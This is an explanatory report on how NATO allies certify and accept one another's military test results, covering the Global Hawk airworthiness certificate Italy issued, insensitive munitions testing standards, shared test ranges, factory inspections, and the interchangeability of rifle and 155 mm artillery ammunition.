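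Their list of questions for the government also mentions an agreement between NATO's purchasing agency for the drones and the Italian military airworthiness authority. The two organisations were therefore working together by June 2013, more than two years before the first RQ-4D flew. NATO did not recognise the Italian authority until October 2018, so it had chosen the authority as its certifier long before formally assessing it.

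Italy adapted its own regulations to this one drone. Before the certificate was issued, the Italian authority, the Directorate of Air Armaments and Airworthiness (2018), issued a rule under which a design organisation that it recognises holds the drone's design data. This organisation must investigate faults, find their causes, decide how to correct them and report to the authority. The rule gave Italian officials an organisation that had the data and had to answer to them, which would have been very useful in Germany. It does not prove that the officials saw every American design document.

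The authority handed over the type certificate at a ceremony in Rome in October 2019. *NATO's RQ-4D Global Hawk Remotely Piloted Aircraft Gets Military Type Certification* (The Aviationist, 2019) quotes the authority's director, Basilio Di Martino, who credited "fruitful cooperation with the US authorities", and the U.S. Air Force in particular. He did not say what evidence the Americans had provided.

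Certification in Italy was slow, even with American help. According to the Bundestag's *Auslieferung der ersten NATO-Drohne Global Hawk und Ausbildung deutscher Drohnenpiloten*, the process took years, ran into problems and missed a target of April 2019. Test flights in the United States were also delayed. Jennings (2019) reported that the first drone landed at Sigonella in November 2019, a month after the ceremony.

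It is harder to establish where the certificate allowed the drone to fly. The Aviationist's account of the ceremony mentions no geographic limits. It reports that Italy's civil aviation authority helped obtain an official radio callsign so that the drone's pilots could talk to civil and military air traffic controllers. This shows preparation for flights near other traffic, but not that the drone could use civil airspace freely.

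NATO's airworthiness policy does not cover airspace control, operating procedures or crew training, so a government could accept Italy's finding that the drone was airworthy and still close its own airspace to it.

The other 14 countries relied on Italy's certificate instead of each issuing their own. Italy's approval satisfied NATO's policy for the whole fleet. Italy also entered the drones in its own military register, and the Directorate of Air Armaments and Airworthiness (2019) set the rules for their periodic inspections. One authority therefore remained responsible for airworthiness after the ceremony, which is simpler than having 15 countries each interpret the certificate for their own fleet.

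Because Germany stayed in the programme, it came to rely on an Italian certificate for a close relative of the drone it had given up trying to certify. Some German politicians had seen this possibility early. In June 2013 de Maizière said Germany would agree on common certification requirements with Italy. In the September debate, Grübel suggested that Germany might buy the newer Global Hawk for itself if Italy certified it.

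### Why the outcomes differed

Access to design evidence is the best-supported explanation. German officials complained about missing data, and the likely cost of replacing it was central to the decision to cancel. In Italy, a recognised organisation held the design data, and the head of the authority publicly credited the Americans. People tend to thank their partners at ceremonies, but his remark is consistent with the Italian rules.

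NATO's drone was also closer than Germany's to the American original. The RQ-4D is a version of the Block 40 Global Hawk, with the same type of ground surveillance radar as the U.S. Air Force's own Block 40s. Germany had taken an older version, which the Americans wanted to retire, and added a German sensor. American evidence would probably have fitted NATO's configuration better, and the U.S. Air Force had more reason to continue producing it for an aircraft it intended to keep.

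Involving the Italian certifier early probably helped too. Knowing about a problem early is not enough, since German officials received warnings in 2001 and still signed a contract that left the problem unsolved. By contrast, NATO's agency had an arrangement with a particular certifier while there was still time to ask for evidence during development. Hunko and colleagues asked the German government whether NATO's contract obliged the manufacturers to help with certification. The answer would reveal a lot about how useful this arrangement was.

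Differences in the rules may also have affected the outcomes. Defense Industry Daily attributes the Euro Hawk's failure to European and international civil standards, while Italy certified the RQ-4D through its military system, under regulations written for that drone. Italy's technical requirements were not necessarily easier to meet, since rules written for one drone can be as demanding as general ones. Comparing the two would require the technical requirements that each country applied.

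If Italy at first confined the drones to military airspace, its officials would have needed less evidence about collisions with civil aircraft. The warning by Hunko and colleagues in 2013 makes such a restriction plausible. But they opposed the programme and were writing six years before the certificate, so their description of the plan is weak evidence of the limits Italy eventually set.

The idea that Italy was willing to accept a higher risk has the least support. No Italian statement about the certificate suggests this, although officials would be unlikely to announce it at a ceremony. The German ministry rejected the Euro Hawk because it lacked the data to establish how dangerous the aircraft was, not because tests had shown it to be too dangerous. Risk tolerance could still have played a part, because an official who accepts years of safe flying as sufficient evidence will ask for fewer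 documents.

### Britain's Protector

Britain has since certified an American drone under its own system. On April 29, 2025, the Military Aviation Authority issued a type certificate for the Protector, the Royal Air Force's version of General Atomics' MQ-9B. According to the manufacturer's announcement, *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (GA-ASI, 2025), the certificate covers flight without geographic restrictions, including over densely populated areas.

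The Protector had first flown in Britain in November 2023. That month the defence ministry told Janes (2023) that it hoped to get the certificate in 2024. The Aviationist's *Protector RG1 Completes UK Certification Enabling Flights Outside of Restricted Airspace* (2025) reported that the drone could fly only in specially restricted airspace until it was certified. Germany had also flown its Euro Hawk prototype at home while certifiers were still at work, but only Britain went on to get a certificate.

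According to ADS's *UK issues MTC for RAF's Protector RG Mk1* (2025), the announcement attributes this to the drone's compliance with STANAG 4671, a NATO airworthiness standard for unmanned aircraft. A manufacturer can learn from a published standard what evidence it will have to produce, before a particular foreign buyer asks for it. Other certifiers who use the standard can also see which requirements that evidence was meant to satisfy, and may be able to reuse much of it.

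It is unclear whether any other buyer of the MQ-9B has reused the British work. A buyer that tried would need to obtain the underlying evidence and compare configurations, much as Britain does when it buys an aircraft that the Americans have certified.

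## Munitions safety tests: one set of procedures, different national judgements

NATO countries agreed long ago on much of the evidence needed to certify munitions, whereas Germany bought its Euro Hawk without settling this for the aircraft. NATO publishes common procedures for testing how bombs, shells and missiles react to fire, bullets and slow heating, and laboratories in different countries follow them. But each country still decides which tests a munition needs, how severe its reaction was and whether to buy it despite a poor result.

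The tests show whether a munition is "insensitive". Under the NATO definition quoted by Britain's Ministry of Defence in *OME Vulnerability (Insensitive Munitions)* (2024), an insensitive munition works reliably when its users want it to, but is unlikely to go off by accident and causes limited damage if it does. An ordinary bomb may detonate in a fuel fire, but an insensitive one should only burn. This matters most on a ship, where the crew cannot move far from the magazine. *STANAG 4439 ed3 Mandatory Reactions & AOP 39 ed3 Response Descriptors* (2013), by IMEMG, a group of 20 European arms companies, attributes most of the damage in the fire on the American aircraft carrier Forrestal to leaking kerosene and then to detonating bombs.

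The U.S. Navy adopted a policy on insensitive munitions in May 1984, according to Tomasello, Ward and colleagues in *Introducing the U.S. Navy Insensitive Munitions Handbook*. NATO's equivalent is STANAG 4439, which member countries ratified in 1998. It has no technical content, and the criteria are in a companion document, AOP-39, whose 2022 edition is 180 pages long.

### The six tests

NATO has a separate STANAG for each of six threats. The table gives the usual method for each test and the worst reaction that still counts as a pass. The test parameters come from *Insensitive Munitions Test STANAG Updates (Part 2)* by Tomasello, Jacq and colleagues.

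| Threat | STANAG | What the laboratory does | Worst reaction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast heating | 4240 | Surrounds the munition with burning fuel at over 800°C | Type V |
| Slow heating | 4382 | Heats it in an oven by 15°C an hour until it reacts | Type V |
| Bullet | 4241 | Fires three 12.7 mm armour-piercing bullets at 850 metres per second | Type V |
| Fragment | 4496 | Fires a metal fragment at 2,530 metres per second | Type V |
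| Reaction of a neighbouring munition | 4396 | Sets off one munition next to others of the same kind | Type III in the neighbours |
| Shaped charge jet | 4526 | Hits it with a jet of metal like that from a rocket-propelled grenade | Type III |

The reaction types run from the mildest to the most violent as follows:

- **Type VI:** no reaction.
- **Type V:** burning.
- **Type IV:** deflagration, a faster burn that builds up pressure and can throw debris.
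- **Type III:** explosion, which breaks the case apart violently without detonating the contents.
- **Type II:** partial detonation.
- **Type I:** detonation.

A munition that deflagrates therefore fails the heating, bullet and fragment tests but passes the other two.

These pass marks are judgements, and IMEMG disputed two of them. It argued that slow heating happens in closed spaces such as a ship's magazine, whose steel walls would stop the debris from a deflagration, so a Type IV response should pass. It also pointed out that the standard fragment hits with about 60,000 joules, while the munition it hits must not throw out any piece with more than 20 joules. Anyone close enough to be hurt by such a piece would already be in danger from the weapon that produced the fragment. IMEMG's members make munitions and wanted more of them to pass, but the argument is reasonable. NATO kept Type V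 as the limit for both tests.

The sympathetic reaction test, which uses neighbouring munitions, has an agreed minimum stack volume of 0.15 cubic metres. The reason for this figure had been forgotten, and in 2018 the United States tried to find it. According to NATO's *Sympathetic Reaction Test Procedures for Munitions* (2020), the figure is close to one-eighth of a standard pallet load, and the working group accepted this as the presumed explanation.

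### One missile from plan to purchase

When the U.S. Navy develops a missile, the programme office begins with a threat hazard assessment, according to Tomasello and colleagues. The assessment traces the missile's life from the factory to its use or disposal and lists the dangers it could face, such as a fuel fire on a ship's deck or gunfire at a truck carrying it. The office uses this list to justify which standard tests it will run, which it can leave out and whether it needs others.

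A panel of specialists, the Munitions Reaction Evaluation Board, then reviews the test plan. The standard set has 12 tests, two for each threat. In each pair, the laboratory usually tests the missile once in its packaging and once in the most dangerous condition outside it, but both slow heating tests use packaged missiles. Each test destroys at least one expensive missile, so nobody runs enough tests to estimate how often the missile would react badly.

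The board scores each reaction using film, blast measurements and a record of where the debris landed. Suppose the missile burns in both heating tests and when the bullets hit it, but deflagrates when the fragment hits it. If it also passes the tests with a neighbouring missile and a shaped charge jet, it has passed five of the six tests.

The Navy can still buy a non-compliant munition if the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior Pentagon body, allows it. Every two years, the Navy's programme offices submit plans to the council for improving their munitions. If the council approves a plan, the Navy can buy the non-compliant munitions in it for those two years. The Navy needs a separate waiver from the council to buy a non-compliant munition outside the plan.

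In Britain, the project team and the Insensitive Munitions Assessment Panel would have set a target for each of the six tests before the team signed the contract. The team could then have agreed a lower contractual requirement because of cost, time or military need, if the command that would use the missile accepted it. The panel scores the results but does not accept the risk. The official accountable for the missile has to explain why it fell short, what the failure means for safety and when the missile might improve. According to the Ministry of Defence, the people who own the resulting risk must accept it.

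Both countries could therefore approve a missile that failed the fragment test. But the American approval covers a two-year plan, while the British one depends on how a particular command will store and use the missile.

### Scoring the same reaction differently

Public cases of two national panels scoring the same test differently are hard to find. Panels do much of their work out of public view, and many shared records are open only to government staff or approved users. There is better evidence of how such a disagreement could arise.

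In *L-153 Insensitive Munitions Response Descriptors Summary Report* (Eich, Bordachar and colleagues, 2009), experts from Germany, France, the United States and Britain reported that assessment panels needed more definite thresholds for scoring. They also warned that arbitrary thresholds might fail to reflect real improvements in safety.

Four years later, IMEMG had found problems of this sort in the third edition of AOP-39. To count as burning, a reaction must not throw out pieces with more than 20 joules of energy beyond 15 metres. Measuring the energy of every piece is difficult, so assessors use its weight and where it landed. A 100-gram piece launched with 20 joules can travel at most about 35 metres, but one found at that distance may have had up to 100 joules if it flew at a less efficient angle. IMEMG concluded that a panel could declare the reaction Type IV or Type V without considering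 its real physical effects.

Some scores depend on what the panel thinks caused the damage. A fragment can crack an aluminium case even if the explosive inside does not react, and the crack can look like the result of a Type III or Type IV reaction. The laboratory could check by shooting an inert copy first, but that costs money. A munition that merely burns can also fill a strong package with gas until the package bursts. The standard did not make clear whether the flying pieces of the package counted as part of the munition's response, so a panel that counted them could fail a munition that another panel would pass.

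A panel could also change its verdict because NATO had changed the rules. Earlier editions of AOP-39 allowed fragments with up to 79 joules. A light fragment with 50 joules could have been acceptable under the second edition but not the third. A later edition gives separate figures for steel, aluminium, tungsten and plastic. In January 2026, Pudlak's *NATO IM Portfolio Update* described mathematical corrections to the curves that relate fragments to energy, and a proposed new method based on energy density.

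Munitions of the same type can also react differently to the same test. *L-248 Variability of Munition Response to Operational and Peace Time Threats* (van der Voort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that British specialists got different reactions when they repeated a bullet test several times under conditions meant to be identical. The report attributes this mostly to chance, though the aim and tilt of the bullet may also have differed slightly. Two countries that each test one missile could therefore disagree even if their laboratories and panels do everything the same way.

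The same report examined many tests by the U.S. Navy and the French procurement agency and found that the reaction type assessors assigned correlated with the strength of the measured blast. The scores therefore seem to reflect something physical, but the correlation does not establish that an American and a French panel would agree about a borderline case.

### How national policies differ

Much of the comparison between countries comes from the Munitions Safety Information Analysis Center (MSIAC), a NATO project office in Brussels. Its member countries founded it in 1991, and they fund and direct it. It had 14 members in 2018, including Australia and South Korea (Sharp and Pope, *Supporting the Munitions Safety Community*, 2018). Its specialists answer technical questions and maintain databases of test results, accidents and munitions classifications.

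In the early 2000s, a NATO committee wanted to resolve the fundamental differences between national policies on insensitive munitions (IM) before it revised STANAG 4439. The resulting comparison, *L-091 Rev Insensitive Munitions National Policies* (Marchandin, 2004), found that the STANAG was flexible enough to allow different national approaches. *Review of IM policies across the nations* (Collet, MSIAC, 2022) still found three main approaches after several revisions of the STANAG.

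Some countries aim for munitions to pass all six tests and grant a waiver when one fails any of them. The waiver may expire, and officials then have to reconsider the munition.

France and Italy both grade munitions on three levels, which France expresses as stars, but their pass criteria differ. A French two-star munition would not necessarily reach Italy's second level. Italy also requires a heavy fragment test, which is not one of NATO's six, so a complete set of results from another country might not be enough for an Italian assessor.

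The United States, Britain and Australia tailor the tests and the required result to each munition. The United States makes limited use of waivers. Britain and Australia do not use waivers and instead ask whether officials have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a rule Australia also applies to aircraft. Finland's policy similarly calls for munitions that are "as insensitive as reasonably practicable" while meeting performance requirements.

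As with aircraft, a munition that passes all six tests may still need a cheap fix under this principle, while one that fails two may be accepted if the only remedy would be extremely expensive or make the weapon useless.

Countries also differ in what they mean by "insensitive". According to the Ministry of Defence's *OME Vulnerability (Insensitive Munitions)* (2026), Britain uses the word for the process of making munitions less vulnerable, not as a label for munitions that meet AOP-39. If a British document says that a missile followed the insensitive munitions policy, a foreign buyer should still ask how the missile performed in the tests.

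Countries also exempt different munitions. Collet lists these exemptions, among others:

| Country | Exempt from assessment |
|---|---|
| Canada, Finland | Ammunition in hazard division 1.4, the category for explosives that present only a small hazard |
| France | Munitions with little explosive that pose no serious danger in storage and transport |
| Germany | Usually, small arms ammunition below 12.7 mm |
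| Norway | Munitions that can explode all at once, if military needs rule out an insensitive version or none exists |
| Britain | Munitions facing a threat much more violent than anything they could do themselves |
| United States | Small arms ammunition without explosive or incendiary projectiles; certain explosive-powered devices |

Most of these exemptions concern items that could do little damage, but Norway's can apply to munitions in the most dangerous category. Norway may have good reasons to buy such a munition when there is no alternative, but an ally planning to store it on a ship would still want to know how it behaves in a fire.

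Exemptions limit the evidence that countries can share. If nation A omits the shaped charge jet test because it considers the threat irrelevant, nation B has no results to judge for itself. B has to obtain a munition and run the test.

### Why the same munition is often tested twice

Anyone who transports or stores munitions also needs a hazard classification. It tells them how dangerous a load is and, along with the quantity, how far to keep it from people and buildings. Most NATO countries, and perhaps all, base their classifications on United Nations publications, according to Knoblett in *United Nations Changes to Explosives Hazard Classification Benchmarks*. The UN divides explosives into six divisions:

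- **1.1:** could explode all at once.
- **1.2:** mainly dangerous because of flying debris.
- **1.3:** mainly dangerous because of fire.
- **1.4:** only a small hazard.
- **1.5:** very insensitive substances that could still explode all at once.
- **1.6:** extremely insensitive articles.

Several UN tests resemble NATO's. In one, the laboratory puts packaged munitions on a bonfire. In another, it sets off one package in a stack to see whether the others go off too. But the UN tests cover munitions only as transported, while NATO's also cover unpackaged munitions that are ready to use. The UN bonfire test also requires screens around the fire to record flying debris, and the comparable NATO test does not. A laboratory that runs only the NATO test may therefore lack the evidence for a UN classification.

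The difference is especially clear in slow heating. NATO's *Slow Heating Test Procedures for Munitions* (2020) sets a standard rate of 15°C an hour, while the UN test for munitions that might qualify for division 1.6 uses 3.3°C an hour. Heating the oven from 50°C to 200°C takes 10 hours at the NATO rate and about 45 at the UN rate. The NATO procedure warns against using results from one heating rate to predict the outcome at another, so a country that wants to know about both may need to run both tests.

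The United States removed some of this duplication in 1998, when its classification officials began accepting four of the insensitive munitions tests in place of UN tests, provided the laboratory met some extra requirements. Britain also encourages project teams to combine the two sets of tests. But a NATO working group was still complaining in 2018 that duplication wasted effort. It also reported, in *Insensitive Munitions Hazard Classification Harmonisation* (Pope, Sharp and colleagues), that countries sometimes classified or assessed munitions differently.

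MSIAC's *L-215 A Review Of International Hazard Classification* (van der Voort, Collet and Ferran, 2020) compared the classifications that sixteen countries have contributed to its database, with a special interest in ammunition that countries had classified differently. Only government staff from MSIAC's members can use the database, so outsiders cannot easily tell how common or serious the differences are.

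A mistaken classification can also affect whether a country runs insensitive munitions tests. MSIAC (2021) warned that putting small arms ammunition in too low a category may lead a country to underestimate the danger. Canada and Finland exempt division 1.4 ammunition from assessment, so if either put a munition in that division by mistake, it could skip the tests that might have revealed the mistake.

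### Merging the two sets of tests

A NATO working group is drafting AOP-4864, which would let a laboratory collect the evidence for both purposes in one series of tests. Pudlak, who chairs NATO's working group on insensitive munitions, presented the draft at a conference in Phoenix in January 2026. The group's primary goal is to cut both costs and time by 50%, and its secondary goal is to cut them by 25%. Pudlak did not report any savings so far.

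The draft covers five of NATO's six tests. Its guidance tells laboratories how to satisfy both sets of rules:

- **Fast heating:** use NATO's large pool of burning fuel.
- **Slow heating:** use the UN rate of 3.3°C an hour.
- **Bullet:** use NATO's three-bullet method, but hold the munition so that the bullets cannot knock it out of place.
- **Fragment:** use NATO's faster fragment.
- **Neighbouring munitions:** use NATO's method with a few changes to meet the UN requirements.

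For slow heating, the combined test uses the UN's rate instead of NATO's faster standard rate. A country that believes a munition is more likely to heat at the faster rate in a real fire might still want a second test, and could reasonably ask for one, since NATO allows a different heating rate when the threat assessment supports it.

The first draft leaves out the shaped charge jet test because hazard classification does not currently require it. But classification specialists told the working group that they already use jet test results and that these should count towards their assessments. According to Pudlak, a later version will therefore include the test. Until then, countries that need the test for their insensitive munitions assessment will have to arrange it separately.

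The draft also asks assessors to consider a "whole body of evidence", which can include small-scale tests on the explosive as well as full-scale tests. This should make a verdict more reliable than one based only on two destroyed missiles. But it also gives national panels more to disagree about, since one panel may trust a small-scale test that another considers irrelevant. The 2018 working group surveyed specialists about hazard classification and received only 15 responses, from eight countries. Most respondents thought additional evidence would increase confidence, but they were divided on whether using it should be a goal.

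### What an ally can reuse

Suppose nation B wants to buy the American missile that failed the fragment test. If the Americans hand over the full record, B's panel can watch the film, check the blast measurements, see how far each piece flew, and score the reaction under its own rules. The panel may disagree with the American board without having to repeat the test.

The record remains useful if the rules change. If NATO adopts the new fragment method that Pudlak described, B can recalculate the energy of the pieces from the old measurements, provided the laboratory recorded enough detail. The NATO procedure for neighbouring munitions helps because it requires laboratories to record the position and mass of each piece of debris. B cannot do this recalculation if it has only a certificate giving the result as Type IV.

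For munitions, the configuration includes the packaging. If B plans to use a cheaper container or stack the missiles more closely, the bullet test on an unpackaged missile could still be useful, but B would probably need new evidence about whether one missile can set off the next.

The American decision to buy the missile despite the failure is much less useful to B, which may have smaller ships with less room to store the missile away from the crew.

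A country that urgently needs a munition could be tempted to ask for less safety information. Britain's munitions safety panel will assess an urgently needed munition on whatever information is readily available. But the Ministry of Defence warns that the panel will be unable to help if the project team provides no information and cannot show that it tried to get any.

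## Common test procedures and shared test centres

Under NATO's munitions safety procedures, each country runs the tests in its own laboratory and scores the results with its own panel. Allies share more of the work in other fields. They test equipment on one another's ranges, inspect factories for one another, and rely on two laboratories to test rifle ammunition for the whole alliance.

### Procedures written by four countries

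France, Germany, Britain and the United States wrote International Test Operations Procedures (ITOPs) for testing military equipment. If all four tested in the same way, each could use data from the others' test grounds. One of these procedures, ITOP 1-2-601 from 1998, covers laboratory vibration schedules, according to Vibrationdata, a website for vibration engineers.

A radio in a military truck may shake for thousands of kilometres. A laboratory tries to reproduce the damage in a few hours by bolting the radio to a shaking table. A vibration schedule specifies how hard the table shakes at each frequency, in which direction and for how long. Without a common schedule, a French laboratory might shake the radio gently for a day and an American one violently for an hour, and neither could make much use of the other's report.

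Laboratories also need to measure in the same way. In a vibration test, a sensor on the vibration table and one on the radio's case can give quite different readings of the same shaking. Engineers therefore need to agree on where to put the sensor, the temperature of the radio, whether it is switched on, and how to record the results. Even then, a country with rougher roads than the test schedule assumes could not be sure that the radio would survive on them.

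A common procedure makes test data easier to accept but doesn't oblige anyone to accept them. Under some American guidance on munitions safety testing, testers may substitute an international method for a national one only if they determine that it is technically equivalent or better. The guidance lists one ITOP, 05-2-619, among comparable national and international standards. It is unclear how actively the four countries still maintain the ITOP series as a whole.

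### Testing on an ally's range

Section 2350l of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lets the American defence secretary, with the secretary of state's consent, sign agreements under which countries test equipment at each other's facilities. The visiting country pays the direct costs of its test, but pays indirect costs only to the extent that the agreement specifies. Indirect costs can include supervision, office supplies and shared utilities, according to FindLaw's *Cooperative agreements for reciprocal use of test facilities* (2024).

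Congress passed the law authorising the International Test and Evaluation Program in 2001. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, runs the programme. Before it existed, allies generally bought American test services through foreign military sales, according to DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)*. An earlier DOT&E report, *International Test and Evaluation (IT&E) Program*, lists bilateral agreements with Canada, Australia and nine European countries. Japan signed one in March 2024. There are also two multilateral agreements, one with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and another with France, Germany, Italy and Britain. DOT&E dates the second to January 2021.

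These agreements set only general terms. According to DOT&E, the countries sign an arrangement for each project that identifies the equipment, place, dates and responsible organisations, as well as the financial, legal and security terms. In US fiscal year 2024, 33 arrangements and similar documents were in effect. Twenty allowed tests in the United States or at an undersea range in the Bahamas, and six allowed tests in Canada, Germany, Norway or Britain.

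Many of the visitors want conditions or equipment they lack at home. The German army arranged to test a new assault rifle at American desert, cold and tropical sites. Canada tests its warships' defences off Hawaii against an American Learjet that simulates anti-ship missiles. The Americans, in turn, use the "Porton Man", a moving, life-size mannequin that wears protective suits while scientists at Porton Down in England expose it to real chemical warfare agents.

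Germany uses the American range but judges the rifle itself, which avoids most of the difficulties of recognition. Germany still pays for the test, but does not need to pay for a desert test range of its own.

Joint testing can save more. Australia, Britain and the United States have an arrangement to test the F-35 fighter together in California until October 2033. Its aims include eliminating redundant test costs and providing test reports. The three countries can use the same flights to assess the aircraft, even if they reach different conclusions.

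The law's rules on agreements and costs do not settle who owns the data, so the countries have to settle that themselves. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Understanding between the United States of America and the Netherlands* (2004), which now runs until 2034, distinguishes information generated by a test from information a country brings to it. It has a section on disclosure and use, and the countries can add special terms for each project. A country that supplies software may restrict how the other uses it. The memorandum also has separate rules on transfers to third parties, which the Dutch would need to check before showing results to another country, such as Norway.

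Either country can refuse to host a test, for example because it would endanger life or property or fall outside the host's national security interests. Under the memorandum, the Dutch can therefore request time on an American range but are not entitled to it.

Some of the newer cooperation concerns autonomous vehicles. A German-American working group has been trying since 2018 to harmonise instruments for testing them. Under a related arrangement, the U.S. Army could transfer measuring equipment and software to a German robotics centre in Koblenz so that Germany could standardise its test procedures and data analysis. A similar group with Italy exchanges procedures for testing how unmanned vehicles manoeuvre and how "weaponized autonomous platforms" perform. DOT&E describes exchanges of methods and data, but no commitment to accept one another's findings.

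### Inspecting a factory for an ally

Allies also inspect factories for each other. Suppose Norway orders missile parts from an Italian factory. Some defects, such as a bad weld inside a sealed casing, are hard to find after delivery, and keeping Norwegian inspectors in Italy would be expensive. Under STANAG 4107, Norway can ask Italy's quality assurance authority to check the factory on its behalf.

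NATO's *Mutual Acceptance of Government Quality Assurance* (2025) sets out the current rules. Norway may ask Italy to inspect goods at the factory only if it cannot satisfactorily check their quality after delivery and considers factory inspection essential to deal with a risk it has identified. Norway sends Italy a copy of the contract and explains the risk. If the Italians find a serious deficiency that prevents them from continuing, they must tell Norway immediately. Italy normally does the work free of charge, but the two countries may negotiate a fee if the costs are unusually high.

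The Italian inspectors check whether the factory is meeting the quality requirements of Norway's contract, not whether Norway ordered the right missile. A poorly designed missile can pass inspection if it meets those requirements.

Italy also takes on little legal risk. If Norway finds defects after delivery, the manufacturer remains responsible and Italy is not liable, even if an Italian inspector signed a statement about the work. Italy must still help investigate. Countries might be less willing to inspect for each other for free if missing a faulty weld could leave them with a large bill.

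Participation is uneven. According to *Foreign governments*, an American defence acquisition rule, the United States and others ratified the agreement with reservations. As of March 2025, NATO's list of contacts recorded no response from Albania or North Macedonia on ratification. Ukraine adopted the agreement as a military standard in October 2025, so it can ask its factories to follow the same quality rules. It cannot use the agreement to request an inspector from a NATO member such as Italy, because NATO reserves the mutual inspections for its members and agencies.

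### Two laboratories for rifle ammunition

NATO has taken common testing much further for small arms ammunition than for most other equipment, because a soldier who runs out of rifle cartridges may have to borrow some from an ally. Its members ratified a standard for 7.62 mm cartridges in 1957, and two years later a Canadian cartridge became the first to qualify under it.

*NATO Small Arms Ammunition Interchangeability via Direct Evidence Testing* (Pellegrino and Kirkman, 2011) described how qualification worked. Pellegrino was then head of NATO's North American test centre in Independence, Missouri, which the United States pays for and staffs. Britain pays for and staffs the European centre at Pendine in Wales.

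A STANAG for each calibre sets out the cartridge's dimensions and required performance. A separate manual specifies the test methods, equipment, sample sizes and the results needed to pass. The tests include accuracy, chamber pressure, penetration, waterproofing and corrosion. Only a government can submit a design, and it must already have declared the ammunition safe for its own forces and bought or produced some.

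The centre fires the cartridge through a fixed set of "nominated weapons", a test that Pellegrino and Kirkman considered one of the most informative. It uses hot, cold and ordinary-temperature ammunition, and both semi-automatic and automatic fire where the weapon allows. NATO chose the weapons to represent those in service, and each had to work with every design that had already qualified.

| Calibre | Nominated weapons in 2011 | Qualified designs |
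|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | Beretta 92F and 12S (Italy); Browning Hi Power (Belgium) | 22 |
| 5.56 mm | Minimi and FNC (Belgium); AR 70/90 (Italy); M16 (United States); L85A2 (Britain); G36 (Germany) | 22 |
| 7.62 mm | M240B (United States); L7A2 (Britain) | 47 |
| 12.7 mm | M2 (United States) | 4 |

If the cartridge passes the tests, NATO gives the design a number and lets the country print a symbol of interchangeability on the boxes. The better-known NATO design mark, which appears on the cartridge itself, has no official significance in the system. A cartridge with only the design mark should fit the weapon, but NATO does not guarantee even that.

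Qualification applies to a design, but a factory's output can deviate from that design over the years, so countries must submit a sample from each manufacturer every year, or when production resumes. If the sample fails, NATO suspends the qualified status of everything that manufacturer has produced since its last successful test. The country must then remove the symbol from that ammunition or keep it away from multinational forces. Ammunition undergoes further tests after 10, 15 and 20 years in storage.

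The shared centres can settle disputes that the manual leaves open. Suppose a German and a Spanish laboratory can both show that they followed the manual, but they measure different chamber pressures for the same type of cartridge. One barrel may be more worn, one sensor may be reading high, or the engineers may have interpreted an instruction differently. NATO could clarify the instruction, but that would not identify a faulty sensor.

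When two countries' test results differ, a regional centre can fire samples from both through the same barrel, with the same sensor, on the same day. If the difference remains, the cartridges probably differ, and if it disappears, the cause probably lay in one of the national laboratories. Pellegrino and Kirkman list settling international disputes among the centres' duties. The centres also assess reference ammunition and compare ranges, which should help show when a laboratory's equipment is at fault.

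NATO's shared testing of cartridges works partly because the countries agreed in advance on what counts as a pass. Each cartridge gets one result from one centre, judged against those agreed limits. If the countries had agreed only to share the laboratory, they could still argue about whether its measurements were good enough. By contrast, when national panels score how violently a munition reacted to a bullet, they can watch the same film and disagree.

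A shared laboratory also passes on its mistakes to every country that relies on the symbol. A country whose rifle is not among the 12 nominated weapons has weaker evidence that a cartridge will work in that rifle. NATO surveys the weapons in service to keep the set representative, but the set cannot represent every weapon that 32 countries use.

By May 2011, 97 designs from 13 countries had qualified, including two in a 25 mm calibre that NATO has since stopped supporting. Pellegrino and Kirkman, describing their own centre's work, credited the system with letting allies use each other's ammunition in Bosnia, Afghanistan and Iraq. A more recent outside account is also favourable. European Security & Defence's *The NATO Ammunition Interchangeability Challenge in the Land Domain* (2026), by the former NATO land armaments adviser Osman Tasman, attributes the remaining problems to countries that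 occasionally fail to comply. Countries may also skip qualification for ammunition they do not expect to share, such as training rounds.

### 155 mm artillery

Artillery is much harder because a 155 mm round consists of a projectile, a fuze, a propelling charge and a primer, which may all come from different countries, whereas a rifle cartridge arrives in one piece. Ten models each of gun, projectile, fuze and charge would give 10,000 combinations. A NATO staff study of just five producing countries found more than 60,000, according to Tasman. Many would obviously be pointless or unsafe, but many others can only be judged by testing.

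In 2009, France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States signed the Joint Ballistics Memorandum of Understanding to make 155 mm weapons and ammunition work together. Its preamble, quoted in Finabel (2024), recognises the benefits of standardisation and interchangeability. Compatibility was already a familiar problem by 1979, when Pryor's *Safety and Interoperability Agreements* compiled agreements among seven allies on using one another's artillery, tank and mortar ammunition just for training.

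NATO has no shared test centres for 155 mm artillery ammunition like those for rifle ammunition. Tests would be expensive, open-air firings are hard to repeat exactly, and a reference gun would be difficult to choose. Each country therefore certifies its own combinations of guns and ammunition and reports the results to NATO, which compiles them in AOP-29. The compilation is not a NATO approval, and each country decides how to use the results. Because of national rules and a "lack of mutual recognition", countries often repeat tests on combinations that an ally has already reported as safe.

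AOP-29 was also badly out of date. When Tasman wrote, it contained nothing on systems fielded after the mid-1990s. NATO planned to release a new digital version by the end of 2025.

The war in Ukraine exposed these gaps. Soon after the first deliveries, Ukrainian gunners began sending photographs of shells, fuzes and charges to allied headquarters, asking whether they could fire them together and from which gun. If a country had tested the combination and reported the results, the gunners got an answer. Otherwise, experts gave an approximate judgement or could not help.

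Modern War Institute's *Guns and Ammo*, by Major Eric Johnson, an American artillery officer who advised Ukraine in 2024 and 2025, describes how parts that meet NATO standards can still fail to work together. Ukraine was using 17 types of 155 mm howitzer and nearly 50 models of high-explosive shell. Its crews found that American fuze setters could not set fuzes from another NATO country. Both products complied with the relevant STANAG, but the setters' software did not include that type of fuze.

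Other combinations were dangerous. The American M107 shell, first approved in 1958, cannot safely withstand some of the more powerful modern charges. One type of modular charge comes in canisters of five, but a crew may safely use no more than four with an M107, even though each component complies with its standard. Johnson reports that unsafe combinations have damaged equipment in many recorded cases and have also killed members of gun crews.

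Even when a combination of gun, shell and charge is safe, gunners need firing tables for that combination, which tell them how to aim. Without the right data they may miss by tens of metres, according to Online.UA's *NATO to push for standardising shells at upcoming Summit*, and officials complained that manufacturers did not always supply all the data. Ukrainian software can build a rough table from two or three test shots at maximum range, but the table is reliable only for the conditions in which the crew fired them.

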